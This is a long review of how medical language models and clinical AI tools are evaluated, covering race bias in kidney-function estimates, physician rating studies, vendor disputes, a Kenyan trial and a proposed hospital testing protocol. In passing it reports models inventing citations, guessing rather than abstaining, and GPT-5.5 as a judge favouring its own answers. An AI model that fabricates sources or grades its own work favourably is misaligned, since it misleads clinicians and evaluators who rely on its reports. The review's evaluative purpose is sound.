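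A new version of the equation in 2021 left out race, which many specialists had come to see as a social category and a poor stand-in for biology. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended the change, and that transplant programmes had to use race-neutral equations for new patients from June 2022.

Williams (2025) disagrees with the change in *Comment on "Kidney Function and Incident Stroke and Dementia"*. He looked at Black patients whose eGFR fell below 60 only because of the new equation. Their rate of stroke was close to that of people who stayed above 60, which he takes as support for the old equation. But stroke is only an indirect sign of kidney function, and his figures for dementia are less clear. The choice of equation matters little for some purposes. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from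 Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* reports minimal effects on the dosing of diabetes drugs in 300 Black patients.

This is difficult for models because years of text present the old race-adjusted equation as correct. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models about kidney function, lung capacity and other subjects with a history of false racial claims. Several recommended the race-adjusted equation, and some also made debunked claims about lung capacity.

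Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the same problem without asking the models about the equation. They invented 20,000 patients with random age, sex, creatinine level and race (White or Black), and had three models estimate each patient's kidney function. They then fitted each model's estimates with an equation of the same form as the official ones to find the multiplier the model was in effect applying to Black patients.

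| | Multiplier for Black patients | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 97.4 |
| 2021 equation | none | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 111.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 108.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 96.2 |

GPT-4's race multiplier was almost identical to the withdrawn one, Claude's was larger, and Gemini's estimates barely changed with race. GPT-4's larger error was that its estimates averaged 20% above the 2021 equation's, so they were wrong for White patients too. A calculator is a better way to get an eGFR.

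All three models are now old, as are Google's Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) put the questions from the 2023 study to those two models in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*. Med-PaLM 2 correctly rejected the false premises about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, but the answers still had some of the faults that Omiye and colleagues had reported. A current model would probably name the 2021 equation if asked, but it might still use race when it estimates a patient's kidney function, since Mao and colleagues found that models often fail to apply to a person what they correctly state about a group. A good test would ask both which equation to use and what a particular patient's kidney function is.

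### Tests where the answer should change

Drug doses are the clearest case in which a model must account for the patient. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of heparin, which prevents clots. Doctors set the first dose by weight, so a 100 kg patient needs twice as much as a 50 kg patient. In another of the paper's cases, changing the patient from a 24-year-old man to a woman did not change the model's answer.

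Children need doses worked out for their size and age. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* reports how well GPT-5, GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini spotted mistakes in 60 prescriptions for children, in two languages. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%. The lowest figure may be little better than guessing, depending on how many of the prescriptions contained a mistake. All four tools were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60, though this required eight correct answers per prescription. A hospital could not assume that one tool's good score applies to another. GPT-4o's accuracy in English was 76.7%, well below the 100% that other researchers had found on a different set of children's doses.

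Kidney disease also changes the right dose of many drugs. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) found models inaccurate and inconsistent when recommending precise doses for patients with poor kidney function. The study is a case series, a report on a small number of patients, so it can't show how often such errors happen, but similar errors could affect answers about the 84-year-old with an eGFR of 35.

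The results for pregnancy are more encouraging. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, rheumatologists rated four models' answers to questions about family planning, pregnancy and breastfeeding in women with inflammatory joint diseases. They judged all four similarly safe, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave more complete answers than Gemini and Grok. An incomplete answer can do harm, for example if it leaves out that a woman should stop a drug months before she conceives.

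None of these tests of children's prescriptions, kidney dosing or pregnancy advice appears to pair each question with the same question about another kind of patient. A model that advised every woman against every drug could do well on a test of safety in pregnancy, and only matching questions about women who aren't pregnant would reveal the problem. In *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5*, Cornelison, Axon and colleagues (2025) used a list of 87 common over-the-counter drugs, with UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, as the answer key. The model they tested is long out of date, but their list would suit a paired test of newer ones.

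A model may also fail to make good use of the patient's group when a doctor supplies it. In *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2025) found that stating demographic details had mixed effects across six healthcare tasks. Letting models look up current guidelines did not reliably help either.

Evidence on prescribing for frail older people is the thinnest. *Leveraging AI to Advance Age-Friendly Care in the Veterans Health Administration* cites a study in which a system built on a language model found drugs that older patients might stop taking, but had trouble with complicated cases. *Appropriateness over Numbers* describes two sets of rules, both updated in 2023, that could serve as an answer key for a swap test. The American Beers Criteria list drugs that people aged 65 and over should usually avoid. The European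 STOPP/START criteria have 133 rules about drugs that may be unsuitable and 57 about useful ones that doctors may have left out.

A researcher could give a model the same list of medicines for a 45-year-old and an 80-year-old and check whether it objects to the right drugs, and only for the older patient. But a fit 80-year-old may tolerate a drug that would be dangerous for a frail 70-year-old, so the test would also need pairs of patients who are the same age and differ only in frailty.

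## Clinicians' ratings of answers and studies of tools in use

In most of the experiments above, researchers wrote or adapted the questions. Doctors at work ask messier ones, and few studies follow what happens after they read the answer. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. About 37% used exam-style tasks and 40% used simulated cases. Only 1,048 (23%) used data from real patients, and just 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample smaller than 30. The review was done with help from a language model, so these counts may be slightly off, but probably not by enough to matter.

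### Questions with and without published studies

Low, Jackson and colleagues had nine physicians judge five systems' answers to 50 questions in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024; published in *Digital Health* in 2025). The questions were taken from or inspired by doctors' requests for evidence. ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered from memory. OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, searched the medical literature first. ChatRWD ran a new study for each question, using the health records of 63 million patients in the United States.

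An answer counted as relevant and evidence-based only if most of the physicians agreed that it was. The three general models met that standard for 2% to 10% of the questions, OpenEvidence for 24% and ChatRWD for 58%. The general models scored low partly because they often invented citations, and an answer passed only if the studies it cited existed and were relevant. Their scores therefore don't show how often their conclusions were wrong.

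Low and colleagues also searched the literature to find out which questions earlier studies had addressed.

| | OpenEvidence | ChatRWD |
|---|---|---|
| 27 questions with published studies: relevant and evidence-based | 37% | 52% |
| 27 questions with published studies: good enough to justify or change practice | 48% | 37% |
| 23 questions without: relevant and evidence-based | 9% | 65% |
| 23 questions without: good enough to justify or change practice | 9% | 52% |

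Where studies existed, the two tools were too close to separate. Where none did, OpenEvidence gave only two satisfactory answers out of 23.

Many of the researchers work for Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD, and another sits on its board. The nine physicians did not work for the company, but they could tell which system had written each answer. The researchers also chose only questions that ChatRWD could in principle handle, so its lead would probably shrink on a broader set.

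The scoring counted "I don't know" as a failure to answer, even though a tool that searches the literature should report when nobody has compared two drugs in a certain kind of patient. One of the 23 questions was whether women under 35 with ulcerative colitis have fewer hospital stays on adalimumab or on infliximab. A useful answer would give the results for ulcerative colitis in general and add that nobody had studied young women separately.

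ChatRWD's 65% also calls for caution, because its answers rest on new observational studies that no journal has reviewed. Under GRADE, observational evidence starts at low certainty. The physicians found that the study didn't quite match the question in 45% of ChatRWD's responses. In one case, the software had counted antibiotics as migraine drugs. Some of the questions were also poorly suited to health records. One compares survival in lung cancer patients on osimertinib with survival in those on alectinib plus an immunotherapy drug. Osimertinib and alectinib target different mutations, so the comparison would mostly be of two kinds of cancer.

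### A badge for supported answers

Atropos Health has also proposed a way to label answers automatically. Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, describe a framework in which a language model reads the question, the text that a tool retrieved and the tool's answer. It then assigns a badge:

- Green means that the retrieved text directly answers the question and the tool's answer adds nothing to it.
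- Yellow means that the text is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question, and the tool's answer still adds nothing to it.
- Red covers everything else, including answers with invented facts.

Baldwin and colleagues, who all work for Atropos, tried this on 2,972 questions that doctors and researchers had sent the company. Alexandria, the company's library of studies based on health records, received a green badge for 50.1% of them. System, a tool that searches published papers, received one for 44.6%. Perplexity, a general search tool restricted here to academic papers, received one for 21.3% of a random sample of 1,739. Either Alexandria or System received a green badge for 70.2% of the questions.

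Alexandria may have had an unfair advantage. Atropos built it from its own studies, which it had carried out to answer doctors' questions, and the test used questions that people had sent to Atropos. Some of the studies may therefore have been done to answer the test questions, and the paper describes no step to remove them.

In Baldwin and colleagues' data, System and Perplexity together earned a green badge for about 55% of questions, leaving about 45% without one. They conclude that published sources alone leave about 55% of questions without an adequate answer, but that is the figure for System by itself.

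They also suggest that a yellow badge marks a question no study has yet addressed, but the badge is weak evidence of this because it seems to depend heavily on which tool did the searching. System and Perplexity both search published research, yet both received green badges on the same question only 11.1% of the time, compared with about 9.5% if their badges had been unrelated.

The distinction between green and yellow is close to GRADE's idea of indirectness, which makes the framework promising for questions about particular groups. An answer about the 84-year-old with an eGFR of 35 that relies on STAREE should get a yellow badge, because the trial excluded such patients. However, the judging model's instructions cover whether the disease, drug and outcome match, but not whether the patients do, so the model could easily award green. The criteria also don't cover study quality, so an answer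 that accurately repeats a bad study can get a green badge too.

### General models against clinical tools

OpenEvidence and similar products are now common in hospitals, and researchers disagree about whether they answer questions better than general models. The preprint *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the general models were better. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded study with newer models in June 2026, and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the main results.

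| | 500 exam questions | 500 HealthBench items (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

The researchers also tested the systems on 100 real queries that physicians had put to a language model. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), three clinicians from a group of twelve rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had produced it. The general models were again rated higher than the two clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

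OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, arguing in part that the results could be contaminated because the exam and HealthBench questions are public. The journal's reviewers had raised the same concern, and the researchers added the 100 queries in response. The company also alleges that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked to use its system in a competing product and it had refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, stands by the study and says the team made the required disclosures. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, since the researchers released only examples of the queries.

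Contamination is a good reason to distrust the exam scores, but it can't easily explain the result on the 100 queries, which were not public. The exam scores show little anyway, because Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. Later in 2026, TechTarget reported that a newer OpenEvidence model answered all 660 questions in an exam set correctly, while three general models scored at least 99.1%.

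The comparison may also have been unfair because the researchers seem to have updated the general models but reused the clinical tools' old exam answers. The general models in the journal version are newer than those in the preprint, but the two clinical tools' exam scores are identical to the preprint's, for which Vishwanath and colleagues collected the answers between September and November 2025.

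The preprint breaks down its results by body system, skill tested and theme (such as emergency referrals), but not by patient group. The 100 real queries would be too few to divide that way.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. For each one, physicians in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them. The general models could search the web. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. The main measure is:

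win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

It runs from −100% to 100%, and ties count as neither wins nor losses.

| | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7% | −1.5% | −2.1% | −21.1% |
| Clinical utility | 29.6% | −13.7% | 3.5% | −19.4% |
| Quality of sources | 38.8% | −14.1% | −2.7% | −22.1% |

None of the researchers has ties to OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. Those who already used OpenEvidence were more likely to complete it and preferred OpenEvidence more strongly, although physicians without an account preferred it too.

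The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues point out that the queries in the *Nature Medicine* study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, whereas theirs came from OpenEvidence. Doctors probably take different questions to different tools, and each tool did well on its own users' questions. Similarly, in Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians who had a preference chose the company's own DoxGPT more than twice as often as its competitors. A hospital should therefore give little weight to a comparison that a vendor ran or that used questions from one vendor's customers.

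The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored far below the general models on it in the *Nature Medicine* study, but Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers, with a win difference for accuracy of 14.1%. The studies used different versions of the tools and also marked the answers differently. In the *Nature Medicine* study, a panel of AI models marked the HealthBench answers. When Feng and colleagues had three AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the three models' combined rankings had almost no relation to the physicians'. But the AI models, like the physicians, generally ranked OpenEvidence best, so AI marking doesn't obviously explain its low score in the *Nature Medicine* study either.

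Feng and colleagues don't report results by patient group, but they have published all the questions, answers and ratings. They aimed for half of the questions to include information about a patient. One question is whether statins affect cognitive decline in older adults, and another is whether fluconazole, an antifungal drug, is safe in pregnancy. Someone could pick out all the questions about particular patient groups and check whether the ranking changes.

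### What a rater can judge

Feng and colleagues' physicians took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five qualities. A specialist can spot a wrong dose in that time, but can't open the cited trials and check whom they enrolled. In the main analysis, the physicians couldn't have checked the trials this way because the display left out the citations. They still had to rate the quality of the sources, and OpenEvidence's lead was largest on this rating. They may have relied on guidelines and trials named in the text, or on how authoritative an answer sounded.

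Length also seems to have influenced the ratings. Claude's win difference for accuracy was 7% when its answer was longer and −21% when it was shorter. Gemini's fell from 6% to −26%. A longer answer may be better, but length shouldn't matter this much to whether the facts are right. OpenEvidence won more often than it lost even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

Fluency can have a similar effect. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that overall ratings like those in the *Nature Medicine* study give general models an advantage because those models are more fluent and conversational.

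Physicians also often disagree. Among those who saw the same pair of answers, agreement measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities, and only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. Feng and colleagues call most of these values moderate to high, which seems generous, since Low and colleagues describe values of 0.31 and 0.38 in their own study as only fair. Averaging many physicians' ratings removes individual quirks but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

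Such a mistake is likely when the right answer depends on who took part in a trial. Suppose two tools answer the question about statins for the 84-year-old with an eGFR of 35. Both cite the benefit found in STAREE, but only the second adds that the trial excluded people with kidney disease this severe, so the evidence is indirect. A physician who has read the protocol would prefer the second answer, but one who hasn't may well prefer the first, which is much more definite and is accurate, though incomplete.

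Head-to-head ratings also show only which answer is better, so one tool would still have been rated higher if both had left out the kidney exclusion.

### What doctors do with the advice

Studies can avoid rewarding persuasive prose by having specialists rate each possible action instead of the finished answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) did this for 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. A system loses marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out an important one.

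The current version of the study covers models from 2026. Following a system's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing risked it in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Raters are probably worst at noticing these, because an answer that leaves out a vital test can read as smoothly as one that includes it. Clinical tools that search the literature had the lowest error rates, which supports Feng and colleagues' side of the dispute.

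Wu and colleagues also changed case details that should not have affected the advice, and every system performed worse.

Wu and colleagues then ran a randomised experiment with 101 American physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but they were still worse than those that many of the AI systems produced alone. Physicians who used AI averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with it and often left out its good suggestions. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding those suggestions would have made the physicians' plans better than the AI's.

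This is useful evidence about decisions, but the physicians wrote plans for past cases, and no patient received the planned care. The main results compare tools and types of error, not groups of patients.

### Whether patients do better

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured what happened to patients in a Kenyan trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. At 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to check the notes during each visit and offered advice automatically. In an earlier version, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians had to click a button to get feedback.

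Two results gave reason to expect a benefit. OpenAI reported that in a study of 39,849 visits it had worked on with Penda, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the new trial, experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits also preferred those from the AI group. The odds of being rated more appropriate were 74% higher for that group's diagnoses and 71% higher for its treatment plans.

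Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. Within 14 days, treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which seems right.

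Several things could explain the gap between the experts' ratings and the outcomes. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. But the experts judged care from the written record, so the tool may have raised their ratings by improving the notes more than the treatment. On more specific checks, the groups hardly differed. For example, 46% of feverish patients in the control group were treated correctly with regard to antibiotics, compared with 42% in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

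Like the American physicians, the clinical officers ignored much of the good advice they received. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued its most serious warning and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

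Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool's effect varied with age or sex. This is weak evidence, especially for older people, because only 136 of the 9,347 patients were over 55. At the trial's overall failure rate, about three of them would have had a treatment failure, far too few to compare the groups. The evidence is stronger for children, who made up 38% of the patients, but even there the trial could have detected only a large difference. The investigators also excluded women attending for routine antenatal care and people who couldn't consent because of impaired mental capacity. Trials of AI tools can therefore leave out some of the same patients as drug trials.

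## How to test a model before clinical use

A hospital can't tell from published scores whether a tool is reliable for its patients over 75, because researchers seldom report results by patient group. It has to run its own test or have the vendor run one. The table below lists the steps in order, most of them drawn from the experiments in earlier sections. It marks a step "Established" if researchers or regulators already use or recommend it, and "Proposal" if nobody appears to have published it for this purpose.

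| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the use and the patient groups | Established |
| 2. Write matched pairs of questions, one about the pooled finding and one about a subgroup | Proposal |
| 3. Include questions whose right answer is "not known" | Established |
| 4. Ask every question closed-book and with retrieval | Established, though not for matched pairs |
| 5. Change the patient and leave the rest of the case alone | Established |
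| 6. Repeat with new wording | Established |
| 7. Sort errors by direction and possible harm | Each part established, the combination a proposal |
| 8. Compare confidence with accuracy separately for each group | Established for predicting patients' risks, a proposal for remembered evidence |

### Deciding what to test

The hospital first writes down who will use the tool, for which patients and for what decisions. "Supporting doctors" is too vague to test, but "helping pharmacists choose heart drugs for inpatients over 75" is precise enough to write questions for. Similarly, the latest guidance on such tools from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends that developers state the intended users and patients (*Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

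The test should cover the whole product, including its search function and built-in instructions, because the product may do better or worse than the bare model inside it. The FDA took the same view in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not the underlying model alone (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

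One to three patient groups are enough to begin with, since each needs its own few hundred questions. The best groups are those that the hospital often treats but trials often exclude, such as people with poor kidney function.

### Writing the pairs

Each pair has two questions about the same treatment and outcome, one for patients in general and one for a subgroup. A test needs several kinds of pairs because a model can make opposite errors.

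| Question about patients in general | Same question for a subgroup | Right answer for the subgroup | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does tranexamic acid reduce deaths from bleeding after an injury? (Yes) | If treatment starts five hours after the injury? | No, and it may do harm | Applying the average where it doesn't hold |
| Does aspirin help to prevent strokes after a transient ischaemic attack? (Yes) | In women? | Yes, with no credible difference | Inventing a difference |
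| Do statins prevent first heart attacks and strokes in adults at raised risk? (Yes) | In an 84-year-old with an eGFR of 35? | Not known, though indirect evidence suggests a benefit | False certainty, or claiming that there is no evidence at all |

These examples are too famous for a real test, because models recall widely cited findings best. Most pairs should come from less prominent reviews and trials.

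Two clinicians set each answer independently, and a third settles disagreements. They need the full papers and protocols because an abstract may leave out an exclusion that matters. For each question they record the answer, the certainty of the evidence under GRADE, the passage that supports it and the date. If a trial appears to show a difference between subgroups, they use the ICEMAN rating of that difference to choose between the subgroup's own result and the overall one. If the clinicians still can't agree whether the evidence settles a question, it is better to drop the pair than to mark a reasonable answer wrong.

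In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) tested models with 26 yes-or-no questions based on a guideline on deep tooth decay. Two dental specialists separately extracted decision points from the guideline and then agreed on the questions, which a senior colleague checked.

A fixed answer key also avoids some of the problems with clinicians' ratings. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged models' answers to health questions. The panels generally had five or fewer members, and many researchers used five-point scales and their own criteria. Raters' subjectivity was among the weaknesses that researchers reported most often.

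The general and subgroup questions should also have a similar mix of right answers. Suppose "yes" is right for 60% of the general questions and 40% of the subgroup ones. A program that always answers "yes" would score 20 points higher on the general questions without recalling any evidence. To even out the mix, the test can include treatments for which the general question is also unsettled, or for which only the subgroup has had good trials.

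Finally, the questions should stay private so that they don't end up in a model's training text. But hospitals can compare their results directly only if they use the same questions, and *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) emphasises that public tests make this possible. A group of hospitals could share a private set. The FDA is considering a larger version of this idea, in which independent organisations would maintain the test data, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary of the agency's discussion paper by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

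### Running the questions

The hospital puts every question to the tool three times, first with its search switched off, then with search on, as staff would use it, and finally with the right papers supplied. Comparing the three runs helps to show whether a mistake comes from the model's memory, the search or the weighing of the evidence. The hospital could also supply only a paper's title or DOI, as Windisch and colleagues did, to see how much the model infers from the paper's identity. A tool that reweights trials by whom they enrolled needs to be tested with the same questions, because reweighting can create a difference between groups as well as reveal one.

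Next, the testers change the patient in a written case, for example from 45 to 80 years old, and keep everything else the same. The clinicians decide beforehand whether the answer should change. Since models also change their answers when only the wording changes, the testers need to compare every case with a reworded version about the same patient.

Güngör Us and colleagues put their 26 questions to each of four models 36 times, over three days, in the morning, afternoon and evening. Half the time they added the sentence "You are an experienced endodontist." The day and time of day made no significant difference. The added sentence seemed to help DeepSeek and hurt Gemini, but this may have been chance (p = 0.079).

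Their 3,744 answers contain much less information than 3,744 independent answers would, because a model that gets a question wrong in the morning usually gets it wrong in the evening too. By a rough calculation from their statistical model, about two thirds of the variation in the answers came from differences between questions. With only 26 questions, the comparison between models was imprecise. Gemini's odds of a correct answer were an estimated 5.73 times GPT-5's, with an interval from 1.90 to 17.30. Once a hospital has two or three wordings of each question, writing new questions is a better use of its time than adding more wordings.

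They marked an answer wrong if they couldn't read it as a clear yes or no. That rule would not suit a test of evidence about subgroups, because it would penalise a model for correctly answering "not known".

### Is the gap real?

Suppose a hospital has 300 pairs about people over 75, and the closed-book results are:

| | Subgroup question right | Subgroup question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General question right | 150 | 60 |
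| General question wrong | 30 | 60 |

The model got 210 general questions right (70%) and 180 subgroup questions (60%), a gap of 10 points. The 210 pairs in which it got both right or both wrong contribute nothing to the gap, which comes entirely from the other 90. With b = 60 pairs right only on the general question, c = 30 right only on the subgroup question, and n = 300 pairs in all:

gap = (b − c) / n = 30 / 300 = 0.10

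SE of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √87 / 300 ≈ 0.031

The 95% interval is 10 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 to 16 points. If the hospital had asked each question about a different treatment, 600 in all, and got the same scores, the interval would be 2 to 18 points. Pairing the questions by treatment removes some of the noise because both questions about a treatment tend to be hard if its literature is obscure.

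McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, each of the 90 mismatched pairs would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. One would expect about 45 on each side. The test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 900 / 90 = 10

A split as uneven as 60 to 30 would be rare if the model were equally good at both (p ≈ 0.002), so the gap is probably real.

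The test doesn't show what causes the gap. Subgroup questions may be harder to reason about, and the run with the right papers supplied helps to check this. If the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2 when the model has the papers, most of it probably came from poor recall. If it stays at 10, the model has trouble weighing the evidence, or the answer key is wrong.

Both calculations treat the pairs as independent. Five pairs drawn from the same meta-analysis are not independent, and three wordings of one pair certainly aren't, so 300 pairs in three wordings each count as 300 observations, not 900. The hospital can average the results across wordings or choose in advance which wording to score.

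To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like this one, a hospital needs about 230 pairs for each patient group. With 50 pairs and the same proportions, 10 against 5, the interval for the gap would run from −5 to 25 points. A test that small can reveal obvious mistakes, but it can't measure a gap. Spreading 300 pairs over ten groups would be worse, because one group might well look bad by chance, as the Gemini and Libra patients did in the aspirin trial.

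### Harmful errors

Two tools with the same accuracy can carry different risks. Güngör Us and colleagues separated false positives, in which a model endorsed a rule that didn't apply, from false negatives, in which it rejected a rule that did. A false positive could lead a dentist to try to save a tooth's pulp when that is unsuitable, and a false negative could lead to more drastic treatment than the tooth needs. Gemini gave few false positives, but it gave more false negatives when the researchers told it to act as a specialist.

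For questions about patient groups, it helps to count four errors separately: applying the average to a group where it doesn't hold, inventing a difference between groups, giving a firm answer when the evidence is unsettled, and answering "not known" when it is settled. Clinicians then rate how much harm each error could do, without knowing which tool made it. They also need to count omissions, because most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found were omissions.

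Suppose the clinicians find no seriously harmful errors in 100 answers. The true rate could still be as high as 3%. If the tool makes a harmful error with probability p each time, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent answers is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a test finds no harmful errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful errors is about 3 divided by the number of answers tested. For 100 answers, that limit is 3%. At that rate, a hospital whose staff ask the tool 10,000 questions a year would get about 300 harmful answers. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers without a harmful error, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

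The same limit applies within each group. If only 20 of the 100 answers concern pregnant women and none contains a harmful error, the true rate for that group could still be as high as 14%. A vendor's claim that its tool made no dangerous mistakes in testing therefore means little for a group unless the vendor also says how many test questions were about that group.

### Confidence and abstention

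Doctors could cope better with a tool's mistakes if it warned them when it was likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration for a small group, as in this invented example:

| | Questions | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
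|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | 900 | 90% | 91% |
| People over 75 | 100 | 90% | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 88% |

Overall, the model looks only slightly overconfident, but for people over 75 its confidence is 25 points too high. It answered 65 out of 100 questions correctly for this group, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 74%, so the gap is far larger than chance would explain. A doctor who relied on the overall figure would trust the model too much when treating these patients. The hospital should compare confidence with accuracy separately for each group, preferably at several levels of confidence.

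Two common ways to measure a model's confidence are to ask it for a percentage and to read the probability it assigned to the word it chose, such as "yes". *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in six open models on five sets of medical questions. The word probabilities were nearly always better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated percentages were mostly round numbers, and models sometimes gave their own chosen answer a probability below 50%. Most of the models were highly confident even when they were wrong, including on private hospital records that could not have been in their training text.

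These models are now old. Many companies also don't reveal the word probabilities this method needs, and the probabilities are hard to interpret when a model reasons at length before answering. Gu and colleagues mainly measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is different from calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. A model that assigns 99% confidence to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones separates them perfectly but is badly overconfident.

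Asking a model the same question several times and counting how often its answers agree is, on its own, a weak test of whether they are right. The dental study suggests that a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

A well-calibrated model can abstain when its confidence is too low. How low depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. A model that is right with probability p expects to score:

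p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than k / (k + 1). If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. The model in the table would answer the questions about people over 75, because its stated confidence is 90%. But its accuracy on those questions is 65%, so it would lose an average of 0.75 points per question.

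Current models differ greatly in how often they guess instead of abstaining. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This is not a medical test, and a model that readily abstains on general facts may still guess about drug trials.

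The rates also don't account for how many questions each model can answer correctly. A model that can answer 90% of the questions and guesses on 59% of the rest gives wrong answers to about 6% of all questions. One that can answer 40% and guesses on 11% of the rest gives wrong answers to about 7%. The second model guesses on a smaller share of the questions it can't answer, but it is no safer and answers far fewer questions overall.

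For each patient group, a hospital needs to measure how often the tool answers "not known" to unsettled questions and how often it wrongly declines to answer settled ones. It should also distinguish "I don't know" from "the evidence doesn't settle this". A search may find the answer in the first case but not the second, and a doctor would act differently in each.

### Safeguards in daily use

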